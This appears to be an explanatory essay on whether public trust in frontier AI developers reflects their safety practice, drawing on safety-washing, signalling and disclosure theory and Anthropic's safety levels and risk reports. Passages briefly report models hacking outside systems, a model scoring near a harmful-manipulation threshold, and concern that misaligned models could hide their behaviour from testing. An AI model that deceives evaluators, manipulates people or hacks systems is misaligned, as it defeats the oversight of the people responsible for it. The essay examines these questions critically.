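# Does public trust in AI developers track their safety practice? Reputation, self-assessment and safety-washing

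## Public trust, safety practice and safety outcomes

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a handful of others, mostly in the United States and China. They also largely judge for themselves whether their models are safe to release. They test the models, decide how dangerous they are, choose the safeguards and publish documents explaining the decision. Customers, voters and legislators can check little of this, so they have to decide how much to trust what a company says.

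Whether the companies people trust most also take the most care, or have systems that do the least harm, is an empirical question. Perhaps companies should earn trust through safety, but they can also earn it with a product people enjoy or a chief executive who interviews well. People in the industry often talk as if trust and safety obviously went together. When six companies signed a safety accord at the White House in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "Safety is how trust is earned". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described this line as the day's credo.

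Public trust here means what people say in surveys about whether a company will do the right thing. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) averaged answers to three questions: how much respondents trusted AI companies, whether they trusted the makers of large language models to put safety over profits, and whether they trusted an AI's creators to control all its current and future versions. Separate questions covered trust in the technology itself, since someone can find a chatbot reliable but distrust its maker. Usage figures are a poor measure of either kind of trust because, as *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) points out, people also use a technology because it is convenient, because an employer requires it or because they have no workable alternative.

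A company may or may not deserve the trust people place in it. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) makes the usual distinction between trust, a person's decision or disposition to rely on a system, and trustworthiness, the properties that justify relying on it. For a developer, it helps to divide trustworthiness into safety practice and safety outcomes. Safety practice is what the company does to find and reduce risk through testing, safeguards, security, governance and disclosure. Safety outcomes are the harm its systems cause or avoid and their measured tendencies to cause harm, such as how often a model helps with dangerous requests.

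Corvale, an invented company, sells a popular homework assistant. In a national survey, 60% of respondents trust Corvale and 20% distrust it, so its net trust (trust minus distrust) is 40 percentage points. Two engineers test the model for a week before each release. Nobody outside the company sees the model, and its files are stored on a poorly secured server. No serious harm is known so far, because the model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon and no thief has tried the server. Corvale therefore has high trust, poor practice and good outcomes to date, and someone who looked only at its incident record would think the trust was justified.

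Now suppose Corvale hires a proper safety team, which sets up a channel for reporting incidents. In its first year the team logs thirty cases that nobody would have noticed before, newspapers write about them, and net trust falls to 10 points. Corvale's safety practice has improved but its recorded outcomes look worse, and nobody can tell from the count alone whether actual harm went up or down. Outcomes are even harder to interpret when disasters are rare, because a company with a 1% chance of catastrophe every year has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one.

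### What it would mean for trust to "track" safety

The word could mean at least three things, and it is easy to slide between them.

One is agreement between rankings. Order the companies by how much the public trusts them, order them again by the quality of their safety practice, and see how far the lists agree. The usual summary is a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (one list is the other upside down) to 1 (the lists are identical). Spearman's version, for *n* companies with no ties, is

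ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *d* is the gap between a company's two ranks. If five companies rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on trust and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on practice, the squared gaps add up to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. That looks impressive. But there are only 120 ways to order five companies, and eight of them agree with the trust ranking at least this well, so pure chance would produce such a result about one time in fifteen. There are few frontier developers, and any comparison of rankings has to live with that. Rankings also throw away levels: the public could put all five companies in exactly the right order while trusting every one of them far too much.

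Tracking could instead mean that trust in a company rises when its practice improves and falls when its practice gets worse. Testing this requires repeated surveys and a dated record of what the company did. It also requires a way to separate out industry-wide changes in trust, because a scandal at one developer can lower trust in all of them. A positive result would not show that more careful companies are trusted more than less careful ones. Trust in Corvale might fall promptly after it dismissed its safety team and still stay above trust in a more careful competitor.

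The most demanding meaning of "track" is that the level of trust fits the level of safety. Researchers who study how people use machines call this calibrated trust, a term that *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) takes from John Lee and Katrina See. Overtrust leads people to accept wrong answers or hand over tasks and secrets they should have kept, and undertrust leads them to forgo a useful tool. In the same paper's reading of earlier technologies, public confidence has rarely closely matched actual safety.

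A weather forecaster's calibration is easy to check. Over all the days with a forecast 70% chance of rain, it should rain on about 70%. There is no equivalent check for trust in AI developers, because there is no agreed unit for measuring how safe Corvale would have to be to justify the trust of 60% of the public. Researchers can still compare particular beliefs with facts. If most respondents think that government inspectors test every Corvale model, but no inspector does, the respondents' trust is miscalibrated on that point, whatever the right overall level may be.

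Psychologists have separate names for some of these properties. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) lists calibration alongside resolution and specificity. Resolution is roughly how finely trust distinguishes better systems from worse ones, which is close to what a ranking tests. Specificity concerns whether trust attaches to a particular part or moment of a system's behaviour, so it covers change over time. Evidence for one property does not establish the others. Whether trust tracks safety is therefore six questions, since each of the three properties can be tested against safety practice or safety outcomes.

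### Who assesses a frontier model before release

The company that built an AI model does most of the work of assessing its safety. Its staff test for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and attack the model's safeguards to see whether they hold, which is known as red teaming. Managers then decide whether to release the model, often after assigning it a risk level. All of this is self-assessment, in which the developer's own staff use its own criteria to judge how risky its models are and how good its safeguards are.

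Anthropic describes a fairly typical mixture on its transparency hub, which it updated in July 2026. The company runs evaluations at set intervals, brings in outside experts to think through threats, and uses both internal and external red teams. It also names three independent bodies that have tested its models: the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR, a nonprofit evaluator. (Anthropic turns up often in the evidence on this subject because it publishes more than most of its competitors and filed a public prospectus in October 2026. The same tests apply to all developers.)

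Outside testing of this kind depends on developers' consent. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September 2026 that the British institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the institute, but it dropped the request by October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The American government's own tests of models' hacking ability are also voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). A month after the White House finalised that scheme, it had still not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI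 models remains hidden*.

There are decent reasons for AI companies to do much of the testing themselves. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of California's AI law for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) observe that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise. The companies also have the unreleased model, the versions without safeguards and the computing power to run them. Each copy given to an outsider is another that could be stolen. But the same company loses money if a test result delays the launch.

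AI companies also write the standards by which they assess their own safety, a complaint made in the Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) reached a related conclusion from 75 safety documents by three chatbot makers. It found that the documents spread responsibility across companies, users and governments without making clear who is accountable, and present the firms as stewards of AI in a way that limits outside oversight. The study is an interpretive reading of corporate language, so it is good evidence of how companies claim authority over safety, but it doesn't show whether their tests work.

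State laws on AI safety grew out of voluntary promises by developers. In July 2023 seven companies made commitments to the Biden White House on safety testing, research and other matters. More companies joined later, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored them on how well they kept their commitments. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework. Such frameworks set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI followed within months and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. Later that year California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which, as Lawfare recounts, would have required third-party audits, and convened a group of experts instead. Their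 *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The state then passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework. FPF's *California's SB 53* describes the law as the first on frontier AI. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar schemes.

Law has not replaced AI developers' voluntary promises. Anthropic now keeps one framework for legal compliance and another for what it thinks best practice should be. The accord that Huang was celebrating is also voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI; Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*.) California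 has passed a further law that sets up a framework for independent organisations that can test models before release (Albergotti, 2026, *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*).

### Safety-washing

Safety-washing means presenting a firm, product or piece of research as safer than it is, or as safety work when it is not. A company has an incentive to do this when it benefits from looking safe and does most of the checking itself. The term comes from greenwashing, the misleading display of environmental virtue, and from ethics-washing, a charge critics make against firms that publish ethical principles and do little to follow them. Safety-washing differs from AI washing, which Hodge (2026), in *Criminally Overhyped*, defines as exaggerating or inventing a company's use of AI.

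Scholl (2022) proposed the term "safetywashing" in a short post of that name on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed AI risk. The post opens with a two-acre butterfly reserve in California owned by the oil company Chevron. Chevron reportedly spent little on maintaining the reserve and many millions on advertising it, though Scholl took the story from an unfriendly book and warned that it might be misleading. Money and attention were flowing into AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and Scholl expected more people to misleadingly present their projects as contributions to it. One new company planned to train models to operate every software interface and was already calling this the "safest path to general intelligence".

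Scholl may not have been the first to use the word "safetywashing". A commenter on *Safetywashing* remembered hearing it among AI ethics people in 2018, though Scholl had searched beforehand and found little. *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) brought the idea to the Effective Altruism Forum and listed some tactics, including choosing a convenient notion of safety and using the word "safety" for other attractive qualities.

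By November 2023, people with quite different worries were also using the term. In AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology calls a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron. The article applies the label to the whole British-hosted summit at Bletchley Park, drawing on an old lesson of safety engineering that more reliable software is not necessarily safer. By that standard, nearly every safety claim from a frontier developer is safety-washing, which many of the forum users who adopted the term would not accept. This disagreement shows a real weakness in the term. Disputes over safety-washing are often partly about what safety is, so critics can't simply cite a measure like the tonnes of carbon they can use to support a charge of greenwashing.

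The word also has two senses, which call for different evidence. One concerns a firm's image. In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, a coalition attacked the company's "safety" branding, saying the company warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed on. Testing the campaigners' accusation would require evidence of what the company and its competitors do.

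The other sense of safety-washing concerns research. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the term to include passing off improvements in a model's general abilities as improvements in safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing* (the same title as Scholl's post), found a way to measure how far safety benchmarks allow this. They reduced the results of a few dozen language models on standard ability tests to a single capability score per model, then computed Spearman's rank correlation between those scores and the models' results on various safety benchmarks. Where the correlation is high, a developer can probably raise its "safety" result just by training a bigger model.

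Around half the benchmarks were strongly correlated with general capability. MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers often use to measure alignment, had a correlation of 0.79. Two common measures of calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had correlations of 0.96 and 0.20, so a developer that reported only the first could show steady progress on calibration without working on it. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, had a correlation of −0.31, meaning that more capable models tended to do worse. The models tested are now old, and the exact correlations may have changed. A high correlation also doesn't prove that a developer misled anyone, since a more capable model may really have fewer accidents.

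Intent is the hardest part. Suppose Corvale announces that its new model passed the company's safety tests. This could be deliberate deception, if the model failed a test and a manager deleted the result. Such deception has precedents. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the California report's warning that tobacco companies distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. The announcement could also be selective disclosure, if Corvale ran ten tests and published only the eight that went well. There may be an innocent explanation for this, because some results would help an attacker, and SB 53 itself lets developers redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets and security. Or the engineers may have run the wrong tests in good faith and believed the announcement. Scholl thought even greenwashing could be sincere in this way, and suspected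 that people who earnestly care put up some of the hotel signs about reusing towels.

Outsiders see the same announcement in all three cases. Telling the cases apart requires internal records, which seldom become public and can themselves be ambiguous. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the White House accord that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives who brush aside a warning may be hiding a danger they believe in, or they may think the warning is wrong. The remedy depends on the case. Outside testers could catch Corvale's badly chosen tests, and a duty to publish every result would reveal the two missing ones, but a deleted result would probably stay hidden until an insider spoke up.

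## Why a safety claim may or may not carry information

Economists have a theory of when a seller's claims deserve belief. Much of it comes from four papers, written between 1970 and 1981, about used cars, schooling, salesmen and warranties. In each, one side knows the quality of something and the other has to guess it from what the first side says and does.

### Hidden quality and costly signals

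The owner of a used car knows how good it is, but the buyer doesn't. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows that this can stop trade entirely. Suppose cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at 1.5 times its quality. Both sides could gain from the sale of every car. But at a price *p*, only the owners of cars worth less than *p* will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of *p*/2 and is worth only ¾*p* to a buyer. Buyers therefore won't pay the asking price, whatever it is, and no cars are sold.

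Customers can see for themselves whether a chatbot is useful, so the AI market has not failed the way Akerlof's used-car market does. But they can't see most of what makes a chatbot safe. If they can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, they will pay both the same, and the careful one will earn nothing extra for its spending on tests. Akerlof listed guarantees, licences and brand names among the institutions that help. A brand name works because a disappointed customer can stop buying, so it helps less when the person harmed was never a customer.

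Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed how a good seller could stand out, using workers as the example. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and schooling costs the less productive ones twice as much. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else, a more productive worker spends 0.75 on schooling and keeps 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would earn without it. A less productive worker would spend 1.5 and keep 0.5, so they don't get the schooling. Schooling teaches workers nothing in this example, and it informs employers only because it costs less productive workers more.

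The same arithmetic works for AI developers. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth 100, and the public grants it to any developer that takes some visible step, such as allowing outsiders to attack an unreleased model for a month and publish what they find. A careful developer expects few bad findings, so it loses only 40 by taking the step, mostly through delay. A careless one, like Corvale before it hired a safety team, would lose 120 through repairs and embarrassment. Overall, the careful developer gains 60 and Corvale would lose 20. Only the careful developer takes the step, so the public can rely on it as evidence of care. The step is a costly signal, meaning that a careless firm would lose more than it gained by imitating it.

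Suppose that, instead of the month of attacks, there is a document about the company's commitment to safety, which costs either developer 5 to write. Both gain 95 by publishing it, so both do, and the public can't use it to tell them apart. A more elaborate document that cost each of them 60 wouldn't help, because both would still come out ahead, and what matters is the difference between the two developers' costs.

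Once every developer publishes a safety framework, a sensible public stops giving full credit for one, but developers may keep publishing them. Spence found stable outcomes in which every worker gets the schooling because anyone who skipped it would look worse, even though employers learn nothing from it. A safety framework could likewise be an entry requirement.

A cheap document can still be informative if it is dangerous to lie in it. Let *p* be the chance that somebody exposes a careless developer, and *F* the penalty in lost business, fines and lawsuits. Publishing is then worth

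100 − 5 − *pF*

to Corvale, and it stays quiet only if *pF* exceeds 95. With *p* = 0.1, *F* has to be more than 950, nearly ten times the value of the reputation. With *p* = 0.01 it has to be more than 9,500, which may be more than the company could pay, and with *p* = 0.5 anything above 190 will do. (This lets Corvale keep its 100 after exposure. If it loses that as well, the threshold at *p* = 0.1 drops to 850.) The exposure also has to fall mainly on the careless. If journalists were just as likely to accuse a careful developer by mistake, a penalty big enough to silence Corvale would silence its competitor too.

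From the public's side the question is how far a document should change anyone's mind. Say 30% of developers are careful and all of them publish, along with 80% of the careless ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a developer that publishes is careful is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.35.

So the document raises a reasonable observer's estimate from 30% to about 35%. If only 10% of careless developers published, it would raise the estimate to 81%. Silence is much more informative in this example, since a developer that doesn't publish must be careless. But laws like California's SB 53 remove that signal by requiring every large developer to publish. Publication then leaves the estimate at 30%, and any information has to come from the contents and the penalty for misstating them.

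### Costly signals from AI developers

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender if it backs down. Spence's test is a little different in that the signal must be more costly for the bad type, whether or not it involves a promise. The paper's four types of costly signal come from research on how states make threats and assurances believable, such as *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*.

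A developer ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that it would be embarrassed to break, such as a promise to test its models. It sinks costs when it pays up front, for example for large testing facilities. Instalment costs come due later, as with continuing verification of its systems. The developer also pays reducible costs at the start, but it can earn them back. One of the report's examples is research on making models more interpretable, which may well lead to a better product.

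Safety signals differ a good deal in what they reveal about a developer's care. What a public commitment reveals depends entirely on *pF*, because the developer loses nothing by breaking it unless somebody notices and imposes a penalty. A testing facility costs a careless developer about as much as a careful one, so building it mostly shows that the developer has money. Continuing verification by outsiders looks the most informative, because a careless developer has more to fear from each inspection than a careful one.

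The report discusses Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something comparable. Imbrie and colleagues count this as an instalment cost, and as evidence that Anthropic was willing to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to set off. Toner, a co-author, was on OpenAI's board at the time. Anthropic presumably did give up some customers. But companies also delay products that aren't ready, and outsiders couldn't see what an early launch would have earned, so they can only guess how much Anthropic sacrificed.

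### Why silence ought to look bad

In theory, companies that couldn't lie would tell the public everything. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't misstate it, because buyers can count the apples later. If he promises at least six, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since with seven he would have promised seven. If he promises nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore does best to state the exact number. This holds even for a monopolist whose customers have never dealt with him before and never will again.

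Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved much the same thing for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. Buyers assume the worst about whatever he leaves out, so he discloses everything. By this logic, if a developer publishes no results on biological weapons, everyone will infer that its model did badly, and no disclosure law is needed.

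Real audiences don't treat AI developers that way, and both papers help explain why. Grossman's argument applies only to claims that someone can check. He contrasts a claim about the number of apples with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which no patient can verify because nobody has said what "best" means. Corvale's claim to be "industry-leading on safety" can't be verified either, nor can any assurance about how seriously managers took a warning.

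Milgrom's proof also assumes that buyers can detect concealment. Customers of an AI company usually don't know which tests it ran, so they can't tell whether a result was withheld or the test never took place. The proof further assumes that buyers take in everything they are told. Milgrom showed that if they can absorb only a few facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. If Corvale runs forty tests and the public will remember three, the public hears about the best three. A perfectly rational listener would realise that the other thirty-seven results were no better than the worst of those three, but people skimming a launch announcement probably won't.

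Grossman warned that his result fails when disclosure has serious drawbacks, as it does when a test result would help an attacker. CSET lists the tension between transparency and security among the trade-offs that signalling creates. If a careful developer sometimes has a good reason to withhold results, the public can't treat silence as an admission of poor safety practice, and a careless developer can use the same reason as an excuse.

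Grossman thought compulsory disclosure might help when buyers don't know what to ask, as with the many things that could be wrong with a house. Most people are in that position with a frontier model. But he also worried that broad disclosure laws would make sellers, fearing lawsuits, release so much material that buyers could no longer find the important parts. A hundred-page safety framework could inform specialists without informing anyone else.

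When quality is hard to describe, a seller can offer a warranty instead. A manufacturer who knows that its cars seldom break down can cheaply promise to pay when one does. Grossman was surprised that warranties weren't more common, and noted that he couldn't buy theft insurance from the seller of a burglar alarm. An AI developer could similarly promise to pay for harm done by its models, which would cost a careful developer less. This would work for ordinary losses such as a corrupted database, but the promise would mean little for a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

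### How the threat of an audit can backfire

Audiences are less suspicious than Grossman's apple buyers, so activists and regulators try to catch companies that tell half the truth. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) models the effect of this scrutiny and defines greenwash as publicising good news about a company's environmental or social performance without fully disclosing the bad news. In the model, a company can stay silent but can't lie. An activist investigates companies that announce a success without a full account of their results, and sometimes catches and punishes one that hid a failure. Companies greenwash less as the expected penalty approaches the most they could gain, which is the same comparison as *pF* against 95.

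In an invented example, a company called Corvale runs two safety tests on a model. Outsiders add 1 to the company's value for each pass and 0 for each failure. They think the model has an 80% chance of passing each test, and that there is a 50% chance Corvale already has each result. In fact it has both results, one pass and one failure. If it reports both, outsiders value it at 1. If it reports only the pass, they allow for the possibility that it is hiding a failure and value it at about 1.67. If it says nothing, they think it may not have finished testing and value it at about 1.27.

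Without audits, Corvale advertises the pass. If audits add an expected penalty of 1 for doing that, its best choice is to say nothing. The audits have then stopped the half-truth but left the public with less information. If outsiders had thought there was a 90% chance that Corvale knew each result, silence would have looked like concealment and brought it at most about 0.9, so reporting both results would have been the better choice.

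Heavy penalties for greenwash therefore affect companies with mixed environmental results in opposite ways. Those with a good reputation and patchy knowledge of their own performance tend to "clam up", in Lyon and Maxwell's phrase, while those with a worse reputation or better knowledge tend to disclose everything. So how much companies disclose has no simple relation to how well they perform, which matters when a scorecard gives marks for disclosure. Scrutiny also seems to matter outside the model. Work in Progress' *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (2016) describes a study that identified scrutiny from civil society as a key factor in how selectively companies report their environmental impacts.

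Companies in Lyon and Maxwell's model have no incentive to monitor themselves better, because ignorance is a good excuse for silence. AI developers have other reasons to test their models, such as wanting them to work, but a rule that punishes developers only for hiding what they knew still gives them a reason not to look for problems. Lyon and Maxwell propose that governments encourage or require internal monitoring, which makes the excuse less believable and audits more effective.

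### Measured effort and shared reputation

Even an honest and complete report can mislead if work on what it covers has displaced work on what it leaves out. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom describe this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). An employee divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one. A bonus for the measured task draws effort to it, and if the employee's total effort is limited, the other task gets less. In the most extreme case they analyze, an employer who needs both tasks done does best to pay a flat wage with no bonus. A familiar example is a teacher paid by test results, who drills pupils for the test and neglects whatever it doesn't cover.

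Even if everyone at a company is honest, its safety score can rise without the company becoming safer. A scorecard might give Corvale points for publishing documents and for results on well-known benchmarks, but none for securing its servers. If points bring in customers, managers will move engineers from the servers to the benchmarks. The score will go up, and the company could well be less safe. Corvale may not have to move anyone if the benchmarks are among those where Ren and colleagues found that scores rise with general ability, because its score would then go up as its models became more capable.

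Heidy Khlaaf makes a related complaint about Anthropic in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She says its safety policy concentrated from the start on possible future catastrophes and paid too little attention to harm from current systems, including everyday chatbot errors. People who think catastrophe is the main danger will reply that the policy put the effort in the right place. Either way, success by the policy's own measures wouldn't show how safe the product is overall. The theory isn't an argument against measurement, though, because work on one task sometimes helps with another. A team that logs incidents carefully, for example, will probably also find more weaknesses.

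A company's reputation also depends on its competitors. Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett (2002), in *Strategic Responses to the Reputation Commons Problem*, compare an industry's reputation to a shared pasture. When outsiders can't tell companies apart, an accident at one hurts them all. Akerlof had already noted that when buyers judge by an average, the rewards for good quality also go mainly to the group.

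Suppose an accident at any one of five developers would cost the industry 500 in lost trust, spread evenly. One of them, Corvale, could prevent its own accident for 150 but would save itself only 100, so it doesn't, although the industry as a whole would have been better off by 350. The other four have a motive to police Corvale, or to convince the public that they are nothing like it. A joint safety pledge can serve the first purpose, and a company that brands itself as the safe one is trying the second. Both are easy to fake, and a pledge with no inspections lets a careless member benefit from the others' reputation. The oil industry shows some sign of shared blame. Lyon and Maxwell cite research showing that after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to the environment in their annual reports.

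### The race to the top

Anthropic's executives, among others, have argued that competition can make the whole industry safer, which they call a race to the top. In their account, one developer adopts a safeguard at its own expense. Customers who worry about safety switch to it, researchers with the same worry apply to work there, and regulators start asking other developers why they don't do the same. Competitors copy the safeguard to stop their losses, and the first developer has to find another way to stay ahead.

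This argument is stronger than it may sound. Competitors only need to fear losing business, whether or not they care about safety. The public doesn't need to be well informed if a few large corporate customers check carefully and have enough money to spend. Part of the argument also holds without reputation. A developer that runs a safeguard for a year and stays in business has shown that it is affordable, so its competitors can no longer credibly tell legislators that it would ruin them. Safety frameworks went from one company's policy in 2023 to a legal requirement in California two years later, which fits the argument, at least for written policies.

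A race to the top needs somebody who rewards safety by enough to pay for the safeguard and who can see the safeguard itself. Otherwise competitors will copy the announcement, which costs 5, and leave out the safeguard, which costs 120. The race to the top is also in tension with Spence's account of signalling, in which a signal separates careful developers from careless ones only while the careless ones don't imitate it. The race succeeds only if they do imitate it. The leader's advantage therefore has to last long enough to recover the cost of the safeguard, and then disappear because everyone else has actually become safer.

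Reputation also keeps a company careful only if future profits matter enough to it. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that sellers might keep quality high, even when nobody can check it in advance, because they expect to go on selling at a profit. Rasmusen (1989) built a simpler version of their model in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*. As a rough illustration, suppose a reputation for safety brings in 10 a year for ever, which is worth 100 today at a discount rate of 10%, and cutting corners saves 50 at once. A company that expects customers to find out straight away will stay careful. If they would take ten years to find out, the lost income is worth only about 39 today, and cutting corners pays. It also pays if the company expects the race to end in three years, since three years of reputation are worth about 25. Some people in AI expect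 the decisive period to be that short, which seriously weakens the argument that reputation keeps developers careful.

Finally, the leader has to keep going when competitors don't follow. According to The Next Web, Anthropic revised its safety policy early in 2026 so that it commits only to matching competitors' efforts, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead". That position is understandable for one company, but if every developer took it, nobody would go first. Leading by example also has a drawback, because a company has to build frontier models to do it, and that may make its competitors hurry.

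### What the theory predicts

Evidence about AI developers can test several predictions:

- Nearly every developer will publish the cheap things, such as frameworks and risk levels it assigns to its own models. Publishing them will say little about how a company does when outsiders grade it or test its models.
- The public's ranking of developers will agree only weakly with outside grades, because most people can't see safety practice. A weak correlation could also mean that the race to the top has worked and few differences remain, but then the grades should be bunched near the top of the scale.
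- Results that developers choose to publish will look better than the results outsiders get from the same models, and the gaps in what they publish will tend to fall where a model did badly.
- Developers will more often keep promises that anyone can check, such as publishing a document by a certain date, than promises about computing budgets or internal decisions. They will weaken the expensive promises when competitors pull ahead.
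- Practices that scorecards count will improve faster than practices they leave out.
- Audits will change conduct where the auditor can see what it needs and a bad finding costs the company a lot. Certificates in older industries should show the same pattern. Some companies will respond by disclosing less, especially those with a good name and thin testing.
- A scandal at one developer will lower trust in the others, and will do so most where the public can't tell them apart.
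- If there is a race to the top, customers, employees or investors will respond to news about safety by enough to matter to a company's managers, and competitors will then adopt the leader's safeguards as well as its vocabulary.

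## Safety levels and other labels developers give their own models

A safety designation is a level, label or certificate that states the risk or safeguards of a model or company. Frontier developers assign most of their designations themselves, under safety frameworks they also wrote. The frameworks are similar, with capability thresholds, tests and someone who signs off, but they differ in which dangers have a threshold and who makes the final decision.

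### How Anthropic decides on a level

Anthropic's best-known label, the AI Safety Level (ASL), originally described both a model and the safeguards around it, but since October 2024 it has referred only to safeguards. The ASL-3 protections, for instance, include classifiers, which are automated filters that Anthropic trains to block dangerous uses as they happen. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still current in December according to Anthropic (2026), keeps the term for protections already in place. For more dangerous models, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that its systems are safe enough, rather than listing required controls. It concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as a strong argument.

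The thresholds describe what a model can do. A model meets the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a known chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It meets CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new one. Another threshold covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

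The last threshold, for AI that automates research, is partly numerical. One way to meet it is for AI to double the rate of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. If effective computing power used to grow ninefold per year, it would then grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic also has to judge whether AI, rather than extra staff or chips, plausibly caused much of the doubling, and nobody can measure that directly.

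Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, shows how the tests lead to a label. In the biology assessment, participants worked with the model for up to 16 hours on one of two scenarios, and graders scored their reports. In the scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for reports made with an earlier model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new an idea was. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 did not meet CB-2.

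Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and agrees with the conclusion, but complains that Anthropic never explained what score would have changed it. The complaint seems fair, because without a number fixed beforehand, readers can check only that the scores went up, not whether the decision was right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, contains an even clearer example. In a simulated influence campaign, a variant of the model scored within the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had probably become too easy and the targets were simulated people. Those are good reasons to distrust the test, but they would have applied equally to a reassuring score.

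Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5.1 tests itself, with some outside testers. Under the policy, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust must both approve a risk report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the danger anyway.

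In the Mythos 5.2 system card, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, since one judgement is about a model and the other about where research is heading. The distinction matters because Anthropic's policy automatically requires an outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a *model* that has crossed the threshold. Otherwise, a review is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

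### Risk reports

Anthropic publishes a system card when it launches a model. It also publishes risk reports, which cover its models and safeguards together as of a particular date. A new report is due every three to six months. In each one, Anthropic describes how its models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence on each possibility and the protections in place, and assesses whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It redacts the public version and must disclose that it has done so. At least 200 employees receive the full text.

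Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long. Its chapter on misalignment, meaning models that pursue harmful ends of their own, presents an argument in eight numbered claims. The first is that current models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they are doing. Two others are that testing would probably have revealed severe, pervasive misalignment, and that Anthropic would probably stop any harm in time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that several later claims depend on the first, which Anthropic acknowledges. The first claim is also among the hardest to test, because a model that was good at hiding its behavior would look like one that was bad at it.

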